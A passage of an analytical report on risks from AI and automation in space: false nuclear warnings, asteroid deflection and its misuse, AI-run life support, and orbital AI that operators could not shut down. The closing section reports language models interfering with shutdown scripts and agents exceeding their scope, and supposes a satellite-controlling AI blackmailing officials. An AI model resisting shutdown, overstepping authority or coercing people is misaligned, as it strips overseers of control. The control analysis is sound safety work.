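Human control also protects against false alarms only if the person can get information that the machine doesn't have. Petrov could compare the warning with the radars and with his own idea of how a war would begin. If an AI system had already combined all the sensor readings into one probability, an officer in his position would have had much less to check it against. Keeping the separate readings available may therefore matter as much as keeping a human in the loop. The person also needs enough time to decide. A US president might have ten minutes or less to respond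 to a warning, and most of that could be spent finding the president and explaining the options.

Meink defends the weapons in orbit as a deterrent. An enemy that expects to lose its own satellites, or suffer in some other way, has less reason to attack. He told reporters that giving details would weaken this effect. Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes an analyst who describes the disclosure of the weapons as a bid for dominance that will fuel an arms race. Deterrence and an arms race could both result. Deterrence probably makes a deliberate attack on satellites less likely, and fear of debris also discourages such attacks by countries with many satellites of their own.

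But a threat can't deter a software fault or a reflection from a cloud, because nobody chose to cause it. The best protection against these false alarms is not needing to respond quickly. Missiles in silos are vulnerable, so their owner may feel pressure to launch them before an attack arrives. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that has them can wait for radar to confirm a warning, or even for the first explosion, and still retaliate.

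## Moving asteroids and lunar cargo toward Earth

The impact of a single asteroid 1.5 km across could cause a global catastrophe. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) estimated that it would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. The paper put the chance of such an impact in any century at one in a few thousand.

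Space agencies are learning to deflect asteroids, using software for part of the work. A mistake could waste the only chance to stop an impact, and the same methods could in principle steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Only one mission has deliberately changed an asteroid's path, so most of this section is based on calculations.

### How a small push becomes a miss

The Earth moves along its orbit at about 30 km a second and travels its own width in about seven minutes. An asteroid on course to hit it will miss if it reaches the crossing point several minutes early or late. Engineers can change the arrival time by pushing the asteroid along its path years in advance. If *v* is the asteroid's speed, *T* the time it takes to orbit the Sun and Δ*v* the change in speed, the effect builds up like this:

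1. The push changes the size of the orbit by a fraction of about 2Δ*v*/*v*.
2. By Kepler's third law, the time per orbit changes by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δ*v*/*v*.
3. The asteroid therefore arrives early or late by 3Δ*v*/*v* × *T* on each orbit. At speed *v*, that is a distance of 3 × Δ*v* × *T*.

Over a total time *t*, the shift is 3 × Δ*v* × *t*, the same rule that applies to a satellite dodging debris. A push of 1 cm a second, made ten years ahead, gives:

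shift = 3 × 0.01 m/s × 316,000,000 s ≈ 9,500 km

The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, but its gravity also pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. For an asteroid that hits at 20 km a second, this widens the target's radius to about 7,700 km, and the push would still be enough.

Suppose an asteroid is due to cross the Earth's path 5,000 km ahead of the Earth's centre. Slowing it puts it into a shorter orbit, so it arrives earlier. The table ignores the angle at which the two paths cross.

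| Push ten years ahead | Where the asteroid crosses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 km ahead | Hit |
| Slowed by 1 cm/s | 14,500 km ahead | Miss |
| Slowed by 0.2 cm/s | 6,900 km ahead | Hit |
| Sped up by 1 cm/s | 4,500 km behind | Hit |
| Pushed sideways by 1 cm/s | About 5,000 km ahead | Hit |

Pushing a harmless asteroid could be worse than doing nothing. If an asteroid was going to pass 12,000 km behind the Earth's centre and software mistook it for a threat, slowing it by 1 cm/s would shift its path to 2,500 km behind the centre, causing it to hit the Earth.

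A push of the wrong size could also postpone an impact rather than prevent it. If an asteroid passes through one of the small regions near Earth called keyholes, some less than 1 km wide, the planet's gravity bends its path into an orbit that brings it back to hit Earth years later. Astronomers can calculate where the keyholes are, but they can't always predict the effect of a push well enough to be sure the asteroid will miss them.

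### Where AI comes in

Software can help find asteroids, predict impacts, choose a deflection method and guide the spacecraft. Richards and colleagues list several machine-learning programs for the early stages. One uses neural networks to pick out asteroids that could hit the Earth, and another separates real threats from false detections. A third, called Deflector Selector, chooses the technology needed to deflect a particular asteroid.

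A program that overlooked an asteroid would probably do more harm than one that raised a false alarm, because astronomers check alarms. Even a small asteroid could be dangerous if it arrived without warning. The one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. *Paradoxes of planetary defence*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that the same event fifty years later might have set off a nuclear war.

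Predicting an asteroid impact is mostly ordinary physics, and the main source of error is too few observations. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within days, further observations reduced it to almost zero. A system that launched a deflection mission at the first alarm would push many harmless asteroids. With years of warning, there is no reason to automate the decision to launch, and only the spacecraft's final approach to the asteroid happens too fast for people to control.

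### NASA's test in 2022

On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The mission is unrelated to the spacecraft, also called DART, that bumped into its target satellite in 2005.

*Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) describes the spacecraft's approach to the asteroid Dimorphos. During the last month, a ground team navigated using pictures the spacecraft took every five hours. Four hours and five minutes before impact, the onboard program SMART Nav took over. It steered toward Didymos at first because Dimorphos was not yet visible to the camera. It detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and turned toward it 23 minutes later. It stopped manoeuvring two and a half minutes before impact so that the last pictures would be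 sharp. The 579-kg spacecraft struck at 6.1 km a second, about 25 m from Dimorphos's centre.

SMART Nav used conventional image processing and steering rules, not machine learning. It also had an easier task than the 2005 spacecraft, which needed to know its distance from the target in order to stop. To hit a target, a spacecraft only has to keep it in a constant direction while approaching, and a camera can measure direction well.

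The impact slowed Dimorphos by about 2.7 mm a second, according to Space.com's *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). Dimorphos had been circling Didymos at about 17 cm a second, so it slowed by about 1.6%. By the rule above, its orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes should change by three times that percentage, or about 33 minutes, which matches the change telescopes measured.

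The uncertainty was therefore in the size of the push, not in the orbital physics. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) gives an expected change of about 7 minutes if the asteroid had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum. The rest of the change came from rubble that flew back off the surface and pushed the asteroid like rocket exhaust. SpaceNews reported that predictions before the impact ranged from a few minutes to several tens of minutes. Better guidance software could not have narrowed that range much, because the amount of rubble depends on what the asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together.

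The European probe Hera is now studying the result. Its first findings, released on 25 November 2026, include a stadium-sized crater on Dimorphos, a flattened side and a chaotic rotation, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026). Hera also found hundreds of boulders, each several metres across, orbiting the asteroid pair. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that Hera will measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to calculate how strong the push was.

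NASA says that the DART test could not have put Didymos on a path to the Earth. The impact changed the speed of Didymos and its moon around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre a second, which adds up to a shift of about 11 km in ten years.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro argued that anyone who could turn an asteroid away from Earth could also turn one toward it. Large natural impacts are so rare that even a small yearly chance of misuse would make the technology more dangerous than the asteroids. Astronomers would probably detect a large asteroid on course for Earth decades before impact, so governments would lose almost nothing by waiting until then to build a deflection system. Sagan and Ostro therefore supported telescope searches for asteroids but opposed building such a system in advance.

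An attacker would need a suitable asteroid, enough precision, secrecy or at least no effective opposition, and a motive.

Of the 100 or so large asteroids known in 1994, Sagan and Ostro expected only about one a century to pass close enough for an attacker to divert it into the Earth. Astronomers have since found about 900 that are at least 1 km across, which at the same rate gives about one chance a decade. The asteroid 1991 OA, one of the best candidates known in 1994, would have needed nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons to make it hit the Earth in 2070.

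Spacecraft like DART are far too weak to steer a 1-km asteroid into Earth. An asteroid that size has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, the one DART hit. If it were going to miss Earth by 200,000 km, about half the distance to the Moon, an attacker acting ten years ahead would have to change its speed by 21 cm per second, which would take more than 20,000 impacts like DART's.

Aiming at the Earth is also harder than aiming away from it. A defender can push too hard and still succeed, but the attacker in this example would have to get the total push right to within about 4%, or to within a fraction of 1% to hit a chosen country. No single push is that predictable. Sagan and Ostro expected attackers and defenders alike to "herd" a large asteroid with a series of smaller explosions, measuring its path after each. This makes the precision achievable, and they were probably right that hitting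 the Earth somewhere would not be vastly harder than missing it.

Their argument that an attacker could keep the deflection secret is weaker. They doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million km away, and suggested that an attacker could hide the flashes behind the asteroid, but the changed orbit would still be visible. To measure DART's effect on Didymos, volunteers around the world timed 22 passes of the asteroid in front of a star, and researchers combined these timings with radar and other data. The attacker's push would be about 18,000 times larger. Unlike those volunteers, observers might not know where to look, and the asteroid could spend months hidden behind the Sun, but it seems very unlikely that such a change could be hidden for ten years.

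Other countries could then try to push the asteroid away. They would need rockets and probably nuclear devices, which Sagan and Ostro wanted governments not to prepare. The countries would have years to build these if they discovered the threat early enough.

A motive is also hard to find. A government able to send nuclear weapons to an asteroid could already destroy its enemies with missiles in half an hour. Redirecting an asteroid would take years, might kill the government's own people, and would give everyone else time to respond. Sagan and Ostro replied that some leaders don't care about survival, and cited Hitler's order in 1945 to destroy what Germans needed to live. They also worried about religious fanatics and careless technicians. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody would ever want to redirect an asteroid toward Earth, but such a leader would need thousands of skilled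 people to cooperate for years.

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, disagrees with Sagan and Ostro. It notes that the idea of using asteroids as weapons goes back to the Cold War, when people called it "Ivan's Hammer".

The dilemma now looks different for large and small asteroids. Astronomers have found nearly all of the large ones, and Daly and colleagues write that no known asteroid threatens Earth for at least the next century. This strengthens the case against keeping nuclear deflection systems ready, since there is less natural risk for them to reduce. But many asteroids big enough to devastate a region remain undiscovered. Impactors like DART could deflect some of these while adding very little to anyone's ability to cause a global catastrophe.

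### What AI would change

AI would make it easier to steer an asteroid, which requires repeatedly measuring its path and calculating the next push, far from Earth and possibly for years. A capable autonomous spacecraft could do this with a much smaller staff, leaving fewer people who might refuse to take part or warn others. This is probably AI's largest contribution to the danger, although it is conjecture.

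Finding a suitable asteroid doesn't require AI, because the orbits are public and an ordinary computer can search them. AI can't supply nuclear explosives, shorten the journey much or hide the new orbit from telescopes. Defenders could use similar software to check thousands of asteroids for unexplained changes in orbit.

Error or sabotage during a real deflection is more plausible than an attack that redirects a harmless asteroid toward Earth, because the threatening asteroid would already be on its way and an intruder would only have to make the mission fail. The untested autonomous defence system that Richards and colleagues warn about is most dangerous in this situation, especially if governments had time to send only one spacecraft. If they had decades, they could push the asteroid early, measure the result and make corrections.

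### Throwing cargo from the Moon

In February 2026, Elon Musk told staff at his AI company xAI that he wanted a factory on the Moon to build AI satellites and a mass driver to launch them into deep space, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, says the company intends to build such a launcher. In August, Musk told investors that robots would help build the factories, according to Gerut's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

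A mass driver is a long track of electromagnets that switch on in sequence to accelerate a load. The Moon suits mass drivers because it has no air and a load needs to reach only 2.4 km a second to escape. The physicist Gerard O'Neill suggested the idea in 1974. He and his colleagues later worked on a design for a track several kilometres long that they believed could launch 600,000 tons a year, according to David, in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*.

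The plan is still far from being carried out. Musk gave no schedule for the launcher, and SpaceX warned in an earlier filing that its lunar plans depended on unproven technology and might never be profitable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

Cargo falling from the Moon would reach the Earth at about 11 km a second, with about 60 megajoules of energy per kilogram. A 15-kiloton bomb, roughly the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, releases about 63 trillion joules. Matching it would take:

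63,000,000 MJ ÷ 60 MJ/kg ≈ 1,000,000 kg, or about 1,000 tonnes

A launcher on O'Neill's scale could throw that much in about 15 hours, but this calculation leaves out the atmosphere. The air above each square metre of ground weighs about 10 tonnes, and an object loses most of its speed unless it weighs at least as much per square metre of cross-section as the air in its path. A ball of rock would have to be about 5 m across, or about 200 tonnes. The baseball-sized pieces of ore that O'Neill proposed launching would burn up. Natural rocks with about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb enter the atmosphere every few years and rarely hurt anyone.

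An attacker could instead launch dense metal behind a heat shield. If a one-tonne piece reached the ground at 5 km per second, it would release as much energy as 3 tonnes of TNT. That could destroy a building, but a global catastrophe would require an enormous number of such pieces.

Lunar cargo would also be difficult to aim. An error of 1 m per second at launch, or about one part in 2,500, would move the point of impact by roughly 100 km, so the cargo would need thrusters to hit a city. The launch track can't turn, and the Moon always keeps the same face toward the Earth, so cargo from a launcher built for deep space might not be able to reach the Earth without thrusters. The flight would take about five days, and other countries could see the cargo through telescopes. As with asteroids, a government that wanted to bomb a city would have faster and more accurate ways to do it.

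AI would matter mainly because it might let the site run without people. Ordinary control software can time the magnets, but if robots ran the factory and the launcher, an intruder could redirect many loads before anyone arrived to cut the power. The added danger to people on Earth would still be small compared with the danger from existing missiles.

People on the Moon would be at greater risk from a simple misfire. A load that left the track at 1.8 km a second would be too slow to escape the Moon. With no air to slow it down, it would circle the Moon and come back a little over two hours later, within about 40 km of the launcher. A 5-tonne satellite would hit with the energy of about 2 tonnes of TNT, possibly close to the base that launched it.

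## Stations and settlements that depend on AI to stay alive

People in a spacecraft or a base on another world depend on machines to keep a small, sealed volume of air breathable. If the machines fail and nobody repairs them in time, everyone inside can die. There is no public evidence that any crew has let a machine-learning system control its air supply, so the evidence below comes from conventional software, human pilots and calculation.

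### How long a crew can last

A crew needs air pressure, oxygen, water, cooling, shelter from radiation, and equipment that removes the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Jones's *Design and Analysis of a Flexible, Reliable Deep Space Life Support System* estimates how long three people would survive without some of these in a habitat with about 100 kg of air, or roughly 80 cubic metres. The table combines his figures with two accounts of exposure to vacuum, The Engines of Our Ingenuity and *Human Exposure to the Vacuum of Space*, which draws partly on animal studies. The rows on leaks, cooling and radiation are judgements.

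| What the crew loses | Time available | Could Earth help a crew on Mars? |
|---|---|---|
| All air pressure at once | About 12 seconds of useful consciousness, 60–90 seconds for a rescue | No |
| All oxygen in the air | A few minutes | No |
| Pressure, through a leak | Minutes to days | Only if the leak is slow |
| Carbon dioxide removal | About 2 days | Yes |
| Drinking water | About 2 days as a safe limit, though people can live longer | Yes |
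| New oxygen | About 3 days | Yes |
| Cooling | Depends on the spacecraft | Probably |
| Shelter in a severe solar storm | Often hours | Only with early warning |

People on Earth could help a crew on Mars with most of the slower failures, even with a round-trip signal delay of up to 44 minutes. They could not help when Mars passes behind the Sun, which interrupts communication for far longer than the crew could survive without carbon dioxide removal.

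The time a leak allows depends on the size of the hole and the volume of air. Air at room temperature escapes into vacuum at about 200 cubic metres a second for each square metre of hole, so the pressure falls from *P*₀ to *P*₁ in roughly:

time = *V*/(200 × *A*) × ln(*P*₀/*P*₁)

In August 2018, flight controllers detected air leaking through a 2 mm hole in a Soyuz capsule docked to the International Space Station (ISS), according to Bartels (2018). The crew patched the hole. If they hadn't, the pressure in the station, which held about 1,000 cubic metres of air, would have taken about six days to fall from 760 to 550 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), roughly the pressure on a 3,000 m mountain.

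### What controls life support today

On the ISS, conventional software runs most of the life-support equipment, and people on the ground monitor it around the clock. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) describes the main US air scrubber, which has two beds of absorbent mineral. One bed traps carbon dioxide while the other, heated and open to space, releases what it has trapped. Valves then switch the beds' roles. The backup is a canister of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide without any software.

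NASA has used a machine learning tool, the Inductive Monitoring System, to help flight controllers monitor the station. It learns from past readings what normal operation looks like and flags anything unusual, but the controllers decide what to do. Richards and colleagues propose virtual assistants that would detect, diagnose and resolve faults in air and water systems. Resolving faults would require much more authority than detecting them, because the assistant would have to operate valves and pumps.

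A Mars crew would have more reason to want such an assistant. An ISS crew can get help from Earth within seconds and return home within hours, but Jones points out that a crew in deep space can't quickly get spare parts or come back before the planets align.

People also miss faults that software could catch. In December 2013, while engineers spent several days on a faulty valve in the ISS cooling system, nobody noticed that a heat exchanger was still getting colder, according to the *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study*. If the water inside had frozen, it could have burst the exchanger and let toxic ammonia into the cabin. A monitor trained with machine learning might have caught the problem, but a simple low-temperature alarm could have too.

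### Nauka: software that nobody could stop

On 29 July 2021, the 20-tonne Russian module Nauka docked with the ISS. About three hours later, its thrusters began firing to pull it away. The Moscow Times' *ISS Docking Mishap Could Have Knock-On Effects* reports that a Russian space official blamed a control system that operated as if the module had not docked yet. Russia's space agency blamed a short-term software failure, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021).

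Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, wondered whether the alarm was false until he saw the thrusters firing on video, he said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald. Nobody could turn them off because Nauka could take commands only directly from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was 70 minutes away. Controllers instead fired thrusters on another module and then on a docked cargo ship to counteract them. Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes, reportedly because they had run out of fuel.

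The station turned through about 540 degrees, at up to 0.56 degrees a second. This stressed its structure, and controllers locked the solar arrays to protect them. Controllers on the ground lost contact with the station twice, for four and seven minutes. NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) says the crew was never in danger. Flight director Scoville agreed, but he had declared a spacecraft emergency, his first in seven years in the job.

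The Nauka incident shows that people can recognise a software fault almost immediately and still be unable to stop it. It isn't evidence about machine learning, because Nauka's software followed written rules. A switch on the station that cut power to a new module's thrusters would have avoided the 70-minute wait.

### Mir: a pilot without instruments

On 25 June 1997, a Progress cargo ship hit Russia's Mir station while the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering it manually. Progress ships normally docked automatically, guided by a Ukrainian radar system. That system had become expensive, so Russian controllers asked Tsibliyev to test a manual alternative by steering the 7-tonne ship from inside the station, using a television picture from the ship.

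A similar test in March had nearly ended in a collision after the picture failed. Controllers suspected interference from the radar, so they turned it off for the second test, which also deprived Tsibliyev of distance and speed readings. *Collision in Space*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains why the picture was a poor substitute. An object of width *L* at distance *r* spans an angle of about *L*/*r*. If it approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of:

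growth rate = *Lv*/*r*²

If the station is 30 m wide and the ship approaches at 5 m a second, the station's image widens by less than a hundredth of a degree each second at 1 km. At 250 m it widens 16 times as fast, but the ship is only 50 seconds away. According to *Collision in Space*, Tsibliyev realised at about 250 m that the ship was approaching too fast. He braked and tried to steer past, but the ship hit the station's Spektr module at about 3 m a second and punctured the hull.

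The crew had about 28 minutes before falling pressure would force them to leave. NASA's *Collision and Recovery* recounts that they sealed off Spektr in about 11 minutes, even though cables ran through the hatch and they lost a minute trying to untie a hatch cover. In a 20-cubic-metre capsule, the same hole would have left them about a minute and a half.

The crew then lost power for a day and a half. With the computer down, American astronaut Michael Foale held his thumb against the stars to estimate how fast the station was spinning, and ground controllers used his estimate to stop the spin. People had caused the collision, but they also improvised a recovery that no programmer had planned for.

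The two accidents support opposite changes. In the Nauka accident, people needed a way to overrule the software, while Tsibliyev needed the measurements the automatic system would have used. Manual control is of little use to a crew if turning off the automation also turns off the instruments.

### Taking over after months of watching

Tsibliyev had last practised on a docking simulator four months earlier, because Mir didn't have one. He was also exhausted, with only two days of rest in that time, so it's impossible to tell from the collision how much the lack of practice mattered. After the crash, some cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator also missed the docking port or hit the station, but in many of those tests the simulated ship was harder to control than the real one had been.

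Better evidence comes from aviation, where Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for a study published in 2014. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. A crew would need these skills if life-support software failed, because they would first have to work out which readings were true.

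Such confusion can be fatal within minutes. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots stalled it, and less than five minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. A crew that knew carbon dioxide was rising would have much longer to respond.

A Mars crew might watch software run their ship for six months or more before they had to overrule it. They could carry a simulator and regularly practise taking over when something fails, including when the display is wrong. Nobody has tested how well such practice preserves the skill over a journey that long.

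### How a monitor could hide bad air

In a hypothetical case, three people on Mars live in a habitat with 100 kg of air. Their ageing carbon dioxide sensor drifts upward on humid nights, and a machine-learning monitor trained on a year of past readings corrects for this drift. The scrubber never failed during that year, so every overnight rise in the training data was a sensor error.

1. At 11 p.m. a valve sticks and the scrubber stops. The air contains 2.5 mmHg of carbon dioxide, which is within NASA's hourly limit of 3 mmHg. Each sleeper breathes out about 27 g an hour, so the level rises by about 0.4 mmHg an hour.
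2. The sensor detects the rise. The monitor classes it as the usual drift, subtracts it and displays 2.5 mmHg. Hitomi's software similarly corrected for a drift that didn't exist.
3. The true level passes 3 mmHg at about 12:15 a.m. The alarm uses the corrected reading, so the crew sleeps on.
4. By 7 a.m. the level is 5.8 mmHg. Astronauts have reported fatigue and nausea above 4.5 mmHg. The crew wakes with headaches, sees a normal display and blames a bad night.
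5. People who are awake breathe out more. By 11 p.m. the level is about 17 mmHg, above the 14.9 mmHg that the crew of Apollo 13 endured after an explosion crippled their ship in 1970.
6. After a second day it is about 32 mmHg, or more than 4% of the air, and the crew may be too ill to repair the scrubber.

Jones gives a faster rise, 3% a day, but that is for carbon dioxide's share of the air by mass. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so its share by volume, which determines its pressure, rises by about 2% a day.

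This fault would probably not kill anyone during the first night. It could kill the crew only if the monitor kept making the same mistake by day, with errors far larger than any in its training data, and three people ignored worsening symptoms. NASA exposes astronauts to carbon dioxide in training so that they learn to recognise their own symptoms (Law, Young and colleagues, 2017, *Carbon Dioxide Physiological Training at NASA*).

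A simple independent alarm would break the chain at the third step or soon after. It needs its own sensor, battery and siren, and a fixed limit that the learned monitor can't adjust. With a limit of 5 mmHg, the alarm would wake the crew at about 5 a.m. But *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) puts typical levels on the ISS at 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, so on a similar station that alarm would go off often and the crew might silence it. An alarm set at 8 mmHg would cause fewer false alarms. It would sound at about 10 a.m., more than a day and a half before Jones's two-day limit, and the crew could then open their lithium hydroxide canisters.

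The alarm also has to be where people sleep. In weightlessness, warm breath doesn't rise, so fans have to move it away from a sleeper's face. If the fan failed in a 2-cubic-metre sleeping cabin and no fresh air got in, carbon dioxide there would reach about 6% in eight hours, while a sensor in the main cabin might detect almost no change.

### Sabotage and control of the air

A person living inside a habitat could damage it without hacking anything. Russian officials said publicly that somebody might have deliberately drilled the hole found in a Soyuz capsule in 2018. NASA rejected later claims in Russian media that one of its astronauts was responsible, and Russia has not published a full explanation. The case shows how hard it can be to find the cause of even a simple hole, but it doesn't establish sabotage.

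AI could help a saboteur hide a slower attack. Someone with the ability to retrain the monitor in the example could teach it to treat rising carbon dioxide as a sensor error, and the result would look like an accident. The independent alarm would defeat this attack too, unless the saboteur also disabled it.

Whoever controls the air could also use it to rule people. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh who has written extensively about liberty in space, argues that settlements there could easily become tyrannies because residents can't leave and whoever runs the oxygen supply can threaten their lives. He recommends designing settlements so that no single group controls the oxygen.

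In a habitat with one shared atmosphere, a ruler who threatened to shut off the scrubber would be threatening everyone, including themselves and their supporters. The threat would be more credible if each room had its own valves. AI could then control the supply room by room and carry out orders that a human technician might refuse, though all of this is conjecture.

Removing the doors and valves between rooms would make coercion harder, but it would also make leaks more dangerous. Mir's crew survived a leak because they could seal off one module. Giving each resident a private reserve of oxygen and lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide, might be a better protection. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day and breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide, which takes at least 1.1 kg of lithium hydroxide to absorb. A month's reserve would weigh about 60 kg, plus its containers.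 It would be expensive to send to Mars, but it would protect residents from equipment failures as well as from a ruler who threatened to cut off their air.

### Why one fault could kill a whole settlement

Everyone in a small settlement may depend on the same few machines, and if the ventilation fails, they can't open a window or go outside as they could in an office on Earth. Even a backup can have a hidden link to the system it is supposed to replace. Weeks after the collision, Mir's crew discovered that they couldn't switch on their Soyuz escape capsule while the main station had no power. Similarly, two habitats with separate air supplies could fail together if they ran the same faulty software.

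A permanent settlement also faces the risk for much longer than a single mission. Jones proposes that life support should have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the crew over a whole mission. On a 1,000-day mission, that allows a risk of about one in a million each day. A settlement with the same daily risk would have nearly a 2% chance of losing everyone over 50 years.

Jones finds that current recycling equipment is too heavy and unreliable to meet his target efficiently. For deep-space missions, he recommends carrying enough oxygen, carbon dioxide absorbent and survival water to last the whole journey, while recycling the rest of the water. A permanent settlement can't bring a full supply, so it would depend on recycling, local resources or regular deliveries. This is one reason no settlement exists yet, along with the cost of transport and the lack of any way for a settlement to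 support itself.

The ISS has had people aboard since 2000, but it relies on cargo from Earth and its crew can leave. Evidence from sealed habitats on the ground is also limited. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farmland and artificial ecosystems in Arizona. Over about 16 months, oxygen fell from 21% to about 14% of the air because soil microbes were consuming it. The microbes also released carbon dioxide, which could have revealed the problem sooner, but the concrete walls absorbed much of it. Engineers pumped in oxygen from outside while the crew stayed inside.

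## AI in space that people could no longer switch off

When Nauka's thrusters fired by mistake, nobody could turn them off, but they stopped within about 15 minutes. Some writers worry about an AI system in space that people could not stop for months or years. Nothing like this has happened, so the evidence comes from tests of AI on Earth, known facts about satellites, and calculation.

### How an orbital data centre could escape control

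JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site, claims that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". For such a system to become a serious danger, four things would have to be true:

1. It acts to keep running against its operators' wishes.
2. It controls the commands to its satellites.
3. People can't cut it off in time.
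4. It can do lasting harm before its hardware fails.

An AI system could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. A program can't make further progress on almost any goal once it is off, so one that plans well might treat a shutdown as an obstacle. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down, in some runs even after being told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions conflicted, and that the models they tested complied once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. That is different from resisting an order to stop, though, and none of this evidence shows how a system would behave over years in orbit.

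An AI model that serves customers would not normally control the satellite it runs on, but customers' data and the satellite's commands may share a network. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that Starmind would use radio only as a backup to its lasers, so ordinary commands would probably travel over the same kind of link as customers' data. The test on OPS-SAT showed that guest software can reach controls it was never meant to use. A backup radio would help operators most if it connected directly to the flight computer.

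Operators might also give an AI system control themselves, because nobody could manage a million satellites by hand. *AI takeover using space assets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that space companies will hand decisions to AI earlier than other industries do because their hardware is so remote. AI seems more likely to gain control of satellites this way than by hacking them.

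### What operators could still do

Operators can make an AI system in orbit much less dangerous without stopping its chips. Apart from hitting other objects, the system can affect people on Earth only through its communication links. Turning off the ground stations would isolate it, even though its solar panels would keep it running.

Starmind would be harder to isolate than a single satellite because it would connect to Starlink, whose satellites exchange data directly with customers' dishes as well as with ground stations. SpaceX would have to make Starlink refuse Starmind's traffic. If SpaceX had lost control of Starlink too, it would have to disable the dishes, which would also cut off its internet customers.

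Sending the shutdown order could take time as well. Suppose that an operator has to command each satellite separately by radio, that each command takes 10 seconds, and that 100 antennas work without a break:

- 11,000 satellites: 11,000 × 10 ÷ 100 = 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes
- 1,000,000 satellites: 1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Waiting for satellites to come into view would add to both figures. A single command that every satellite accepted would be much faster, but anyone who stole its key could shut down the whole constellation.

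Many spacecraft carry a timer that puts them into a safe state if no command arrives for several days. A builder could adapt this so that a simple circuit that the AI cannot change cuts power to the AI chips unless a fresh authorisation arrives every day. Operators could then stop the system by no longer sending authorisations. However, a long failure of the ground network would also stop every customer's work.

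If all else failed, operators could stop launching replacements. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that about 9% of the computing power in orbit would fail each year, with no one to repair it. The share left after *t* years would be:

share left = 0.91^*t*

If 9% of the chips failed each year, 62% of the computing power would remain after five years and 39% after ten. Cheap solar cells would also lose about 8% of their power a year, and thrusters like Starlink's are rated for about five years. Meanwhile, chips on Earth would keep improving. But the 9% rate comes from 54 days of failures in one of Meta's computing clusters on the ground, and nobody knows the true rate in orbit. Waiting for the hardware to wear out also wouldn't help in an emergency, because 91% of the computing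 power would remain after the first year.

Shooting the satellites down would be a poor last resort. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million. Even at $10 million a shot, destroying 1,000 satellites would cost $10 billion and destroying a million would cost $10 trillion, and the shots would create debris. Craft that disable satellites at close range could avoid most of the debris, but would need heavy investment to work against a whole constellation. Forethought thinks the defender of a large constellation probably has the advantage, partly because it can launch replacements in batches. An AI system that had lost its operators' support would have no rockets to launch replacements, so governments could gradually destroy or disable its satellites if they had enough time.

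### What it could do in the meantime

*AI takeover using space assets* considers what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost all mental work, could do if it controlled hundreds of commercial satellites but had no people, robots or factories on the ground. It distinguishes between temporary disruption, coercion (forcing people to do particular things) and lasting control. According to the essay, the AI would probably cause disruption easily, by interfering with navigation signals or communications, and achieve some coercion, for example by blackmailing officials with what it had seen from orbit.

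The essay argues that the AI would probably lose control, because governments could turn off the compromised ground stations, repair equipment on Earth and switch to backups, while the AI could not replace even one lost satellite. The essay also estimates that a complete GPS outage would cost the United States about a tenth as much per day as COVID-19 did. This estimate is probably too low, but the argument about replacement doesn't depend on it.

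The conclusion holds only if the AI has nothing on the ground. A capable system would probably also have copies in ordinary data centres and people working for it, knowingly or not. Switching off the satellites would then solve only part of the problem, because most of what made the system dangerous would be on Earth.

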